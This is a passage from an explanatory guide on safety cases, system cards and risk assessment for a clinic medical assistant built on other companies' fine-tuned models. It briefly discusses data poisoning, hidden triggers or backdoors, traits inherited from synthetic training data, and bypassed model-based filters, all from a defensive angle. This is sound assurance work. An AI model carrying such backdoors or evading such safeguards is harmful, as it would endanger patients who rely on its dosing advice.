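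Claims about a model's history are more likely to stay true after these changes than claims about its behaviour. If A trained its model on a certain public dataset, that remains true of the assistant's ancestor whatever B and C did later. A claim that something is absent is less likely to stay true. For example, A may have kept patient records out of its training data, but B could have added some. A claim that the model refuses dangerous requests is the least likely to stay true, since any later training can affect it.

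C cannot safely guess the direction of the change either. McCaslin and colleagues mention an OpenAI model card in which the version with safeguards unexpectedly scored higher on two chemical and biological tests than the version without them. The training that removed the safeguards probably also damaged the model's abilities. C should therefore not write that the assistant is "at least as safe" as A's model just because it has an extra filter.

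C should accept bad news from upstream more readily than good news, because a mistaken warning leads only to some extra testing, while a mistaken reassurance could harm a patient. If A reported that its model often invents medical references, C should assume that the assistant does too until C's own tests show otherwise. If A reported that the model refuses dangerous requests, C has reason to expect a good result but should still run the test.

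A system card should also word each upstream finding so that its source and scope are clear. "A reported that its June release refused dangerous requests in English" includes the source, version and language, so a reader can judge how far the finding applies to the assistant. "The model refuses dangerous requests" leaves out these details and sounds like a current fact about the product.

Sidhpurwala and colleagues suggest that a system card either include a model card as a section or link to it. For C, a link to A's model card is safer because readers of a single document could easily mistake A's results for C's. Chae and colleagues' template likewise lets developers refer to a base model's card but not copy it word for word.

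Often the best solution is to test an inherited claim directly. A's weights are public, so if A also published its test questions, C could run them on both A's model and the assistant. This would change the entry from "inherited" to "tested" and show how much the later training had changed. It would also meet a recommendation from McCaslin and colleagues that developers who tested only a different version estimate how it differs from the one they released. They accept a brief description in words if the developer cannot measure the difference.

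### A passage for the clinic assistant's card

A first draft of C's card might read:

> The assistant is built on a leading open-weight model that has undergone extensive safety testing. Like all AI systems, it may occasionally produce inaccurate or harmful content. Clinics should use appropriate judgement.

The first sentence turns A's test into a claim about the assistant, and the rest would fit any chatbot. C could replace the passage with this:

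> Our staff tested the released version of this assistant in 3,000 English conversations about medicines and urgent symptoms and found no dangerous answers. If real conversations are similar, the test cases were independent and our reviewers missed nothing, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 will lead to a dangerous answer. We have not tested it in Spanish or any other language, because we have no clinical reviewers who speak them, so we ask clinics not to offer it to patients who write in those languages. The assistant is based on a model from developer A, which reported that its June release refused dangerous requests in English. Firm B and our own team have both trained the model further since then, and we have not repeated A's test, so we advise against relying on its result. We also have not tested whether a user can get a dangerous answer by asking repeatedly,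 or searched for hidden triggers. Firm B trained its version on text written by another AI model, and on 17 November 2026 it declined to tell us which one. The assistant may have picked up habits from that model that our tests did not reveal, which makes us less certain that its answers about medicines are safe. To reduce this risk, we tested it with the same instructions it uses in clinics, which clinics cannot change. We asked B on 3 and 24 November whether it had tested its version for safety, and have had no reply. We will review these conclusions if B answers either question, if a clinic reports a dangerous answer or if anyone finds a flaw in A's or B's model. We will repeat our tests before we change the model or its instructions. We last updated this card on 1 December 2026.

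## How should a safety case argue when upstream evidence is missing?

C uses its system card to tell the clinics what it tested and what it could not find out. C's board, and perhaps a regulator, will use the safety case to decide whether C should release the assistant at all. The missing facts about A's and B's work weaken the safety case's argument at particular points.

### The parts of a safety argument

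A safety argument begins with a main *claim*, a statement that is either true or false. Narrower claims support it, and each of those rests on *evidence*, such as a test report. The author also states the *context*, meaning the version, users and setting the claim covers, and any *assumptions*, which the author treats as true without proving them.

Suppose that soon after C finishes its card, A publishes another test of its June release. A asked its model 1,000 questions in English about drug doses and found no dangerous answers. Suppose also that 1,200 of C's own 3,000 conversations involved a dose. C's first draft might then look like this:

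- **Main claim:** The assistant is safe enough to answer patients' questions in C's clinics.
  - **Context:** The released version, with C's fixed instructions, for patients who write in English.
  - **Assumption:** C's list of hazards is complete.
  - **Claim about doses:** The assistant very rarely recommends a dangerous dose.
    - **Evidence:** A's 1,000 questions, with no dangerous answers.
    - **Evidence:** C's 1,200 conversations about doses, with no dangerous answers.
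  - **Claim about emergencies:** The assistant very rarely fails to recognise an emergency.
    - **Evidence:** C's other 1,800 conversations, with no failures.

A's test seems to strengthen the claim about doses, but a reader of this draft could easily miss that the test was of a model that C does not ship.

### A separate argument about confidence

*A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) proposes dealing with such weaknesses in a separate *confidence argument*, which gives the reasons for believing the safety argument. The safety argument then contains only claims about the system and how it controls each hazard. Mixing the two tends to produce a long, rambling argument, with material added "just in case", and reviewers overlook the weak points.

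The author connects the two arguments at *assurance claim points*, which mark each place where the reader has to accept a link between two parts of the argument. In C's draft, one would go between the main claim and the two claims below it, because the reader has to accept that doses and emergencies are the hazards that matter. Another would go beside the list of hazards, and a third between A's test and the claim about doses.

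At each mark, the safety case author has to show that there are grounds for believing the link, that they have identified the assurance deficits, and that those remaining are too small to cause concern. For evidence, the author makes this argument twice, first for its trustworthiness and then for its appropriateness to the claim. Hawkins and colleagues note that trustworthiness is generally easier to argue.

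For example, C may find that A used qualified reviewers for its test, published every question and reported the results honestly, but the test could still be inappropriate as evidence about the assistant. Hawkins and colleagues note that a test can mislead if the testers had a different version of the system. They were thinking of an accident, but this is the normal situation for a downstream developer. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), written by a British network of safety engineers, asks authors to justify any difference between the setting of the evidence and the setting of the claim. C would have to explain why two rounds of further training don't affect dosing advice, and it has no basis for claiming that they don't.

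### What a gap may conceal

Hawkins and colleagues point out that missing evidence may count against a claim if someone later obtains it, so whoever writes a safety case should not treat the gap as neutral. Suppose a programmer claims that a piece of code always returns a value, but nobody has checked it for infinite loops. The writer should ask how probable it is that a check would find an infinite loop.

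Hawkins and colleagues' template lets an author justify tolerating a deficit by arguing either that serious counter-evidence is unlikely to exist or that it would barely weaken the rest of the argument. Their example is an insulin pump whose design documents may be wrong because a patient has altered the pump. They argue that patients with these pumps are generally responsible, that nobody has reported tampering, and that the pump's own checks would probably detect a change and raise an alarm.

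C cannot use either reason to defend A's test. B certainly altered the model, and studies of other medical models have found that such training sometimes makes a model less safe. Nothing in the assistant would raise an alarm if B's data had damaged its knowledge of doses. C should therefore remove A's test from the argument. If C instead added A's 1,000 questions to its own 1,200 conversations, it would claim a lower failure rate than its tests of the assistant support.

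C's own conversations are still good evidence for the situations they covered, because any effects of B's training were present when C ran them. Hawkins and colleagues also recommend checking whether several lines of evidence share the same deficit. Even if A had tested the right version, C would still have no evidence about patients who write in Spanish, since both companies tested only in English.

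### Four ways to respond

The University of York's *Managing assurance deficits* lists four general responses to a deficit: change the design, restrict how people use the system, obtain more information or accept the risk. For C, each response leads to a different claim about doses.

| Response | What C does | What C can then claim |
|---|---|---|
| Change the design | Answers questions about doses with fixed text from the clinic's approved medicines list | Every dose the assistant gives comes from the approved list |
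| Restrict use | Passes questions about doses to a nurse | The assistant does not advise on doses |
| Obtain more information | Puts A's 1,000 questions to the assistant itself | The assistant gave no dangerous doses in 2,200 tests, if it passes |
| Accept the risk | Has a named manager accept the remaining doubt | The assistant gave no dangerous doses in 1,200 tests, and B's data may have effects that C did not see |

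With the approved list, the dose no longer depends on what the model learned from B's data. But C must now show that the assistant recognises when a message is about a dose and identifies the right medicine, and that the model cannot add advice of its own, such as telling the patient to take an extra tablet.

Restricting use gives C the simplest claim, but C still has to enforce the restriction. If C merely instructs the model not to discuss doses, the claim depends on how well the model follows instructions, which B's training may also have changed. A restriction can also create a hazard, because a patient may take the wrong dose while waiting for a nurse to reply. The University of York suggests relaxing restrictions as experience shows that the risk is lower than people feared. C could start with ten common medicines, have nurses review every answer, and gradually add more medicines. It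 would have to be cautious again after any further training, because its earlier experience would be with a different version of the model.

More information may weaken C's argument. If the assistant gives a dangerous dose in reply to 12 of A's 1,000 questions, C has to abandon the claim or choose another response. C can also ask others for information. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) advises downstream developers to ask the upstream developer about matters such as the training datasets and the limits of the model's knowledge. C has already tried this, with little success.

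Accepting the risk takes the least effort and is the easiest response to abuse. It adds no evidence, so C cannot claim any more than before. Hawkins and colleagues say that the effort an author puts into addressing a deficit should reflect the risk it poses. If C could run A's 1,000 questions in an afternoon, accepting the doubt instead would be hard to defend. C also shouldn't count on being warned if B's model turns out to be flawed, because *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* found that flawed models spread through chains of fine-tuning that explicit dependency records do not capture.

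### Defeaters and residual doubts

C's staff want to release the assistant, so they may notice supporting evidence more readily than problems. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) asks safety case authors to search deliberately for *defeaters*, which are reasons why their own argument might fail. They record each defeater in the safety case, along with how they dealt with it, so that a reviewer with the same doubt can find the answer.

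A defeater can challenge a claim, a piece of evidence or the reasoning that connects them. "The assistant confuses adults' and children's doses" would challenge C's claim about doses. "None of our reviewers was a pharmacist" would challenge the evidence from C's conversations. "B retrained the model after A's test" challenges the reasoning, because A's results could be correct and still be weak evidence about the assistant.

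The author can refute a defeater, or change the argument or the system to deal with it. If a defeater reveals an unstated assumption, the author can add that assumption to the argument, with evidence if it needs any. This is risky when upstream facts are missing, because C could write "We assume that B's training did not affect advice about doses", and the argument would look complete again.

According to the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, anything asserted without evidence should be self-evidently true to practitioners in the field. The assumption that the clinics will have electricity passes this test, but the assumption about B's training does not, because anyone familiar with the research on fine-tuning would want to see evidence.

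Some doubts remain even after a thorough search. Bloomfield and Rushby call these *residual doubts* and sort them by the risk they pose:

- **Negligible:** Even many doubts of the same kind would together pose too little risk to matter.
- **Minor:** One such doubt poses little risk, but several might add up to too much.
- **Significant:** The doubt poses too much risk by itself. The author has to treat it as a defeater and remove or reduce it.

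C's doubts about B could easily add up. The gaps about B's generator, settings and safety tests all concern one training run, so a single mistake by B could have caused all of them. C should judge their combined effect instead of dismissing each one as minor. The rating depends on both probability and severity, and estimating the probability numerically is a task for the risk assessment.

Bloomfield and Rushby also say that an author should not treat a doubt as residual if it suggests that a step in the reasoning is wrong. C therefore cannot rely on A's test and also list "A's test may not apply to the assistant" among its residual doubts. It has to show that the test applies or stop using it.

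### What engineers do with software of uncertain pedigree

Engineers had to deal with components of unknown history long before language models. In 2001 the UK Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, published a study of what it called "software of uncertain pedigree", or SOUP. The term covers operating systems, compilers and other third-party products that a safety-related system depends on. *Justifying the use of software of uncertain pedigree (SOUP)* summarises the study, which Bishop, Bloomfield and Froome carried out for the regulator.

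They found that using such software has a real advantage as well as risks. It is usually a black box with limited documentation, and it often has extra functions that could interfere with safety. But if many people use it, they report faults and the maker corrects them, so it can become more reliable than software written for a single customer. After a total usage time *t*, the average time to the next failure should be at least

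*e* × *t* ÷ (*N* × *d*)

where *e* is about 2.718, *N* is the number of faults in the original release and *d* is the number of times a fault causes a failure before the maker fixes it. Suppose a product started with 10 faults, the maker fixes each one after its first failure, and customers have used the product for a combined 1,000 years. The bound is then about 272 years. If an upgrade adds two new faults and customers have used it for only one year, the bound for the new version falls to about 1.4 years.

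Under the formula, C should not count the experience of everyone who has used A's model, because B's fine-tuning was a major upgrade that few people have used. The analogy is also weaker for models in general. The formula assumes that a maker can remove one fault and leave the rest of the product alone, but training a model to stop giving one bad answer may change its other answers too.

Bishop and colleagues recommend defences around the component to guard against faults that testing might miss. They describe how they justified DUST-EXPERT, a program that advises industry on handling explosive dusts. It depended on Microsoft Windows and several commercial programming tools. The team listed the ways each product could fail dangerously and what would detect the failure. For example, if the Prolog programming system produced faulty code, an independent analysis of the code or one of two kinds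 of test should reveal it. The team aimed for no more than one dangerous result in 1,000 consultations and used statistical tests to check this.

C's 3,000 clean conversations support a similar figure, but less convincingly. The DUST-EXPERT team generated tests from a mathematical specification. No specification defines the right answer to every message a patient might send, so C's result depends on its reviewers' judgement.

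C can use several of the same defences, with varying success. One is a *wrapper*, a program that restricts which of a component's functions the rest of the system can use and may check the component's results. A wrapper works well if an ordinary program can tell whether an output is acceptable, for example by checking a dose against an approved list. It works much less well for open-ended advice, where C would probably need another model to judge the text. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that outside researchers have bypassed most defences that rely on a model to recognise harmful requests. Defences built into a system's structure make it less flexible, but their guarantees do not depend on how a model behaves.

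Bishop and colleagues also suggest using two different products for the same job, since they are less likely to fail together. C could have a second model check the first one's answers. But if the second model generated B's data, or is related to the model that did, it could make the same mistakes as the first. C cannot show that its two models are independent without knowing which model generated B's data.

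Inspecting the inside of the component carries over worst. Bishop and colleagues say that engineers may consider source code analysis essential for the most demanding uses. *Integrity Static Analysis of COTS/SOUP* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2003) describes how a commercial product's code was examined to help justify its use in a safety-related system. C has B's weights, but nobody can yet read weights as an engineer reads code. *Software Certification in Nuclear I&C Components* (Energiforsk, 2022) reports that the nuclear industry often looks at how the supplier developed the software instead, partly because some traditional ways of calculating reliability do not work for software. C has few development records from A or B.

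### Components designed for assumed uses

The car industry has a way to assess a part before anyone knows which car it will go into. ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, calls such a part a *safety element out of context*. The supplier has to assume how carmakers will use the part, and a carmaker can rely on the supplier's analysis only if those assumptions match its own design.

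Analysing every possible use is difficult even for a fairly simple part. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, describe an electric motor that one of them helped to assess. A car might have a motor on every wheel, motors only at the back, or one on the rear axle and one on each front wheel. In their experience, analysing all the possible arrangements was more complex than analysing one car. A language model has vastly more possible uses than a motor, so A could not analyse them all.

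A could still use the part of the method that helps C most, by listing the conditions under which it expects its test results to hold, such as questions in English, A's default instructions and no further training. C would then see that the assistant meets only the first condition.

*Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) describes a similar division of work for security. Two products that use the same model can share assumptions about how its developer made it, but the consequences of a wrong assumption depend on the product. The justification for each assumption also has to be up to date. Confirming that an old justification still holds is usually easier than repeating the analysis, but C can confirm it only if A or B publishes it.

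The analogy fails in two ways. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) points out that a machine-learning component learns from incomplete data, which violates the standard's assumption that engineers can fully specify what a component does. Fine-tuning also changes a model more than installation changes a part. A carmaker that rewound the motor's coils would not expect the supplier's safety analysis to hold, and B and C have each done something comparable to A's model.

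### How recent AI proposals treat other companies' models

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes an overall structure that has a place for upstream models. It links arguments about ethics, the whole system, models trained for one purpose and general-purpose models. An optional link connects a model trained for one purpose to the general-purpose model it is built on. C could cover the assistant's fine-tuning in the single-purpose argument and A's model in the general-purpose one. The ethics argument also includes claims about supply chain transparency.

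The safety argument for a purpose-specific model covers its whole development, from selecting the data to monitoring the model in use. Habli and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends treatment for sepsis. It suggested a sudden large change in the dose of a blood-pressure drug in 35% of cases, while clinicians had made such changes in 3% of the same cases. Because the researchers controlled the training, they could change the training method and the information the model received, and the figure fell to 8%. C controls only the last of three rounds of training, so it could try to correct such a problem but might never learn its cause.

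In a safety case diagram, an author can mark part of the argument as "undeveloped", meaning it still needs support. C could use this mark for A's and B's training, and a reviewer would immediately see how much of the argument is missing. But the mark would not make the gap acceptable. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group considers an argument with unsupported claims "not yet sound", even if its logic is valid.

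Other proposals address changes made to a system after approval, which traditional safety cases assume won't happen. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that this assumption fails if another company maintains the model and can update it without notice. It recommends stating the conditions under which each claim holds and renewing the evidence as the system changes. *From Models to Services* says that safety and security claims about a hosted model should state which layers of the service they cover. If C rented the model, its claim about doses should name the host as well as the version, and C should reassess the claim if either changes.

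Some of the experts who reviewed the framework in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) suggested adding a role for "integrators" when a company uses a third-party model, or skipping or replacing certain stages of the assessment. Replacing a stage can be sensible. For example, if C cannot justify A's choice of training data, it can test for some of the effects that bad data might have. Skipping the stage is dangerous, because a safety case with no section on training data may look complete to a reader who does not know it should have one.

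In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that safety cases for leading AI models mostly treat a model as safe because its developer tested it before release and found nothing wrong. In their view, no other safety-critical industry would accept this. The case that an aircraft is safe to fly rests on engineering decisions throughout its development as well as on tests in which it did not crash. Their own example of a safety argument covers development, deployment and the period after release.

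The criticism is aimed at companies that train their own models, which could respond by documenting their decisions. C would find it harder to answer, because it does not know what A and B decided or why. No number of clean conversations would meet this standard. C's best reply is to make safety depend on the engineering decisions it does control. If every dose comes from an approved list, C can explain that decision, test it and show how it prevents the harm.

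C should not assume that a well-structured safety case makes the assistant safer. Habli and colleagues acknowledge critics' point that little robust evidence shows safety cases work as a way to regulate safety. Industries have mostly adopted them because they seem sensible. Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which a company writes the document to justify a decision it has already made. Much of this literature comes from a small group of researchers, many at the University of York, and companies like C have hardly tested it.

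### When a gap should defeat the argument

If C lists every gap as an assumption, it can be honest about what it does not know and still reach the conclusion it wants, but the clinics and their patients bear the risk that an assumption is false. Bloomfield and Rushby set a stricter standard, under which the safety case's author should be confident that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision to release the system.

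C can apply this standard by imagining that each missing fact turns out badly. If C would still release the assistant, it can leave the gap as a residual doubt. If it would not, the gap should defeat the claim when there is a real reason to expect bad news and nothing else in the system would protect patients from the harm.

| What C does not know | If the answer turned out badly | Effect on the safety case |
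|---|---|---|
| Whether A's test questions overlapped with its training data | A's scores would be too high, but C does not rely on them | Residual doubt |
| Whether B tested its version for safety | C would have missed a chance to find problems early | Residual doubt, if C tests for the same hazards |
| Which model generated B's data | The assistant might recommend dangerous doses in situations C did not test | Defeats the claim that the model can safely write its own advice on doses |
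| How the assistant behaves in Spanish | Patients could get dangerous advice | Defeats any claim about patients who write in Spanish |

A reasonable reviewer could dispute the verdict on B's generator and call the doubt minor, because C has tested the actual assistant in 1,200 conversations about doses and most experiments on hidden traits in synthetic data have involved harmless preferences. However, by the rule of three, those tests are still compatible with a dangerous answer in one of every 400 such conversations, and a wrong dose can kill. C can also remove most of the risk fairly easily with an approved list. Without that option, the decision would be much closer.

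A system built on another company's model can satisfy this rule even though nobody can rule out a hidden trigger. C has to show only that patients are protected, not that its model contains no backdoor, and a trigger cannot change a dose that the model does not write. For tasks without a barrier of this kind, C would have to argue that a failure could do only limited harm, or leave the task to people.

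Not releasing the assistant also carries risk. If a clinic has no nurse available at night, some patients will guess the dose or search for it online. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group offers advice on weighing risks against benefits, and C could argue that an imperfect assistant is better than none. This argument may justify accepting a higher risk, but it doesn't establish how large the risk is. C should therefore present the comparison openly as a reason to accept the gap, not as evidence that the gap is harmless.

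The rule ignores the reason for a gap, so C gains nothing by staying ignorant. C could still rate its own doubts too generously, so someone outside the project should check the ratings. Bloomfield and Rushby want the evaluators to finish by writing a "sentencing statement" that explains how they understand the system, how they assess the case and what they decided about release.

Sometimes the best response is to stop using the component. Bishop and colleagues include leaving out software of uncertain pedigree as an option when justifying its use is too difficult. C could go back to A's model and do all the fine-tuning itself. It would lose whatever useful abilities B's training added and would have to repeat its 3,000 conversations, but its safety case would no longer have gaps about B's work.

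If C keeps B's model and changes the design, it has a new version to test. Suppose it repeats the 1,200 conversations about doses and the assistant handles all of them correctly. The revised part of the argument could then read:

- **Claim:** A patient who asks about a dose sees fixed text from the clinic's approved medicines list or gets a referral to a nurse.
  - **Context:** The new version, for patients who write in English.
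  - **Evidence:** C compared the displayed text with the approved list for every medicine and found no differences.
  - **Evidence:** The assistant recognised the question and the medicine in all 1,200 repeated conversations.
  - **Defeater:** The model may identify the wrong medicine. The patient therefore has to confirm the name before any dose appears.
  - **Defeater:** The model may add its own advice. C's software therefore does not display the model's text in reply to a question about a dose.
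  - **Residual doubt:** The model may not recognise an unusually worded question about a dose and may answer it freely. C's software blocks replies that mention an amount of medicine, and nurses review a sample of the rest each week.
  - **Removed:** A's 1,000 questions, because A asked them of a different model.

B's unnamed generator still matters to the residual doubt, because its data may have affected which questions the model recognises. C would have to rate this doubt again if the nurses found dosing advice in the replies they reviewed.

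## How should a risk assessment count what is not known?

In its risk assessment, C has to rate the doubts that its safety case leaves open. Probability is the hard part to rate, because nobody at C knows how likely it is that B's unnamed generator passed on a dangerous behavior or that someone poisoned A's training data.

### Why one number is not enough

Suppose C has to enter a probability that someone poisoned the training data. With no evidence, C might give every possibility the same probability, a rule philosophers call the *principle of indifference*. If the possibilities are "poisoned" and "not poisoned", the probability of poisoning is 1/2. A colleague might instead list "poisoned in pre-training", "poisoned in fine-tuning" and "not poisoned". Each now gets 1/3, so the probability of poisoning rises to 2/3, although nobody has learned anything about the data. If the colleague instead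 keeps "poisoned" as one possibility and splits "not poisoned" into "nobody tried" and "somebody tried and failed", the probability of poisoning falls to 1/3. An author could therefore get a preferred answer by choosing how to list the possibilities.

A single number also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. One assessor might have examined 1,000 datasets similar to B's and found a certain defect in 500 of them, while another has examined none. Both would enter 50% in a spreadsheet as the probability that B's dataset has the defect. If each started out treating every defect rate as equally likely, and both then saw ten more similar datasets, all with the defect, the first assessor's estimate would rise to 50.5% and the second's to 92%.

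In *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) raise the problem that numerical methods in general pass on a number but not the strength of the knowledge behind it. They also warn against using 0.5 to represent complete ignorance, because it suggests more precision than the assessor's knowledge supports.

### Ways to write down ignorance

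The simplest alternative is an interval. Instead of one probability, C gives a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u*:

*l* ≤ P(poisoned) ≤ *u*

The interval from 0 to 1 represents complete ignorance about whether an upstream model or dataset is poisoned. Splitting "poisoned" into two kinds does not change this interval, because the probability of either kind still lies between 0 and 1.

A drawback of intervals is that an assessor who starts from complete ignorance, represented as an interval from 0% to 100%, can never learn anything from an imperfect test. Suppose a scanner catches 80% of poisoned models, never raises a false alarm and finds nothing in B's model. By Bayes' theorem, a starting probability *p* of poisoning becomes 0.2*p* ÷ (1 − 0.8*p*). An interval from 10% to 90% shrinks to about 2% to 64%, but an interval from 0% to 100% doesn't change, because someone who was certain of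 poisoning beforehand would still be certain.

*Dempster–Shafer theory* also gives two limits, but builds them up from the evidence. An assessor divides a total weight of 1 among sets of possibilities, and can leave some of it on a large set without dividing it further. If *m*(*B*) is the weight on a set *B*, the theory defines two measures for any claim *A*:

- **Belief:** Bel(*A*) is the sum of *m*(*B*) over all sets *B* that lie entirely within *A*.
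- **Plausibility:** Pl(*A*) is the sum of *m*(*B*) over all sets *B* that overlap with *A*, which equals 1 − Bel(not *A*).

Suppose C thinks there is a 60% chance that its scanner works on models like B's. If the scanner works, the model is clean, and if it doesn't, the result is no evidence either way. C therefore assigns a weight of 0.6 to "clean" and the remaining 0.4 to the full set of possibilities. The belief that the model is poisoned is 0, because no evidence supports it, and the plausibility is 0.4. These figures stay the same however many kinds of poisoning C lists.

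The computer scientist Audun Jøsang expresses the same information as three numbers that add up to 1: belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*. Here, *b* is Bel(*A*), *d* is Bel(not *A*) and *u* is the gap between plausibility and belief. C's opinion of the claim "the model is clean" is (0.6, 0, 0.4), and total ignorance is (0, 0, 1). A common way to convert observations into these numbers, with *r* cases for a claim and *s* against, is

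*b* = *r* ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2), *d* = *s* ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2), *u* = 2 ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2)

This gives about (0.499, 0.499, 0.002) for the assessor who had examined 1,000 datasets and (0, 0, 1) for the one who had examined none. A reader can now tell the two apart, but C still has to decide what to do about a model with an uncertainty of 1.

### How a small doubt can outweigh the estimate

Suppose an expert is 99% sure that the assistant gives a dangerous answer in at most one conversation in 1,000. If C entered 0.001 in its risk assessment, it would ignore the remaining 1% chance that the rate is higher. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) works out how much that 1% could raise the probability of a dangerous answer.

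Let *y* be the claimed failure rate and *x* the expert's doubt, so that the expert believes with probability 1 − *x* that the true rate is at most *y*. The expert offers no other information. In the worst case consistent with this belief, the rate is exactly *y* if the expert is right and 1 if the expert is wrong, meaning that every conversation ends in a dangerous answer. The expected failure rate is therefore at most

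(1 − *x*) × *y* + *x* × 1 = *x* + *y* − *xy*

With *x* = 0.01 and *y* = 0.001, this comes to 0.01099, about 11 times the claimed rate. In 50,000 conversations a month, C would have to allow for about 550 dangerous answers instead of 50, with 500 due to the doubt. Making the claim ten times stricter with the same doubt would lower the total only to about 505, while keeping the original claim and reducing the doubt to 0.1% would lower it to about 100. To treat one in 1,000 as a safe upper limit, the expert would need 99.91% confidence that the true rate is below one in 10,000.

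This is very pessimistic, and Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is too conservative to be useful without test results. But a single safe conversation rules out an assistant that always fails. The table shows how quickly the bound improves for an expert who was 99% sure beforehand that the rate was at most one in 2,000.

| Safe tests after the expert's judgement | Highest expected failure rate |
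|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 95 |
| 1 | 1 in 332 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,174 |
| 50 | 1 in 1,745 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,984 |

Like the rule of three, the method works only if the tests resemble real use, so it does not cover hidden triggers. The expert also can't use the same tests both to form the original judgement and to improve the bound.

The bound never falls below the expert's original claim of one in 2,000, however many tests succeed, unless the expert makes a further claim. The expert could state how probable it is that the rate is below some stricter figure, though Bishop and colleagues warn that experts estimate such small probabilities badly. The expert could instead give some probability that the system has no faults, which Bishop and colleagues consider more natural for a very simple system with some formal proof that it is correct. Nobody could seriously believe that a language model has no faults,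 but C might believe it of the short program that copies a dose from the approved list.

### What a 95% bound means

C's 3,000 clean conversations gave a 95% upper bound of one dangerous answer in 1,000 (by the rule of three). The 95% means that if many firms calculated their bounds this way from unbiased tests, at least 95% of the bounds would be correct. It is not the probability that the true rate is below this bound, so it does not show that *x* is 0.05. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers and statisticians, and found that people often misread confidence intervals as probabilities about the true value.

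Suppose that 900 of 1,000 assistants give a dangerous answer in one conversation in 1,000, and the other 100 never do. Their makers test each one in 3,000 conversations, and an assistant passes if it gives no dangerous answers. About 45 of the 900 flawed assistants pass by luck, along with all 100 flawless ones. The method is wrong about only 45 of the 1,000 assistants, which is within its 5% error rate. But those 45 are 31% of the 145 that passed, so the probability that an assistant that passed has a rate below one in 1,000 is 69%, rather than 95%.

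To turn a bound on the failure rate into a belief about it, C needs a prior belief. If C considers every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely before testing, then after 3,000 clean conversations it should be about 95% sure that the rate is below the bound. But that prior implies a 90% chance that the assistant gives dangerous answers in more than a tenth of conversations, so it is less neutral than it may look.

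C may also doubt the assumptions behind its tests. Suppose C is 95% sure of the result if the assumptions hold, and 90% sure that they do. It can then count on only 85.5% confidence in the result (0.9 × 0.95). The remaining 14.5% doubt gives a conservative bound of about one dangerous answer in seven conversations. By that standard, C could hardly release anything. It would do better to reduce the doubt, for example by having a pharmacist check whether its reviewers missed any dangerous answers.

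Another option is to make a weaker claim. Bishop and colleagues describe how this worked at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station licensed in the early 1990s. The software in its main protection system was supposed to fail in no more than one of every 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because there was a simpler backup system without software. Later tests supported the weaker claim with high confidence. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) similarly suggests that an assessor who is 90% confident that a system meets a strict safety level may, with some extra modelling, become 99% confident that it meets the level below.

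### Twelve ways to calculate confidence

Researchers have proposed ways to combine the doubts about a safety argument's many claims into one figure. Graydon and Holloway examined twelve of these techniques for NASA in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016). Five use Bayesian networks, which calculate how the probability of one claim depends on others. Six use Dempster–Shafer theory or related methods, and one takes weighted averages.

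Graydon and Holloway first tried to reproduce each technique's published example. They then looked for a variation that gave an implausible result, keeping the original weights and ratings where they could so that nobody could accuse them of misusing the technique. They found a counterexample for nine of the twelve techniques. For two others, the published papers contained no example they could reproduce, and for the last, they could not build a suitable variation.

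One counterexample concerns a Dempster–Shafer technique by Ayoub and colleagues. An analyst rates how far each piece of evidence is sufficient, insufficient or uncertain, and the technique averages the ratings across all hazards. Graydon and Holloway imagined a system with 21 hazards. For each of the first 20, a mathematical proof shows that the designers have eliminated it, and the analyst rates the proof 0.8 sufficient, 0.1 insufficient and 0.1 uncertain. The last hazard has two other kinds of evidence, with a combined sufficiency of 0.815. The average sufficiency is (20 × 0.8 + 0.815) ÷ 21, or 0.801.

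Now suppose somebody entered the wrong premises into the proof for hazard 20, so it proves nothing. The analyst lowers its sufficiency to 0.05, but the average falls only to 0.765. The strong evidence about the other hazards keeps the average high enough that the technique still rates the argument as acceptable, although hazard 20 has no real evidence behind it.

Graydon and Holloway then merged the first 19 hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence. They report that sufficiency dropped to 0.079, which would make the argument unacceptable. However, they appear to have mistakenly divided the total for the three remaining hazards by 21. Dividing by three gives 0.555, with an uncertainty of only 0.075, so the argument would probably remain acceptable under the technique. Their basic criticism still holds, because listing the same hazards differently lowers the result from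 0.765 to 0.555. Splitting "poisoned" in two caused the same kind of problem.

Graydon and Holloway give another counterexample that is especially relevant to missing upstream facts. Using a Bayesian technique by Zhao and colleagues, they lowered the confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.1%, and confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. If C used this technique, it could have almost no confidence in its list of hazards and still report high confidence that its system was safe.

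Graydon and Holloway argue that those who propose a technique have to prove that it works, and they found little evidence that these techniques do. Only two of the twelve had any empirical support, one from an experiment with 31 students and the other from a survey of 21 safety experts. They concluded that nobody should yet rely on these techniques to decide whether to put a critical system into service. They do not claim that the underlying theories are wrong, and the counterexamples do not show that the techniques usually fail.

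### Replies and practitioners' views

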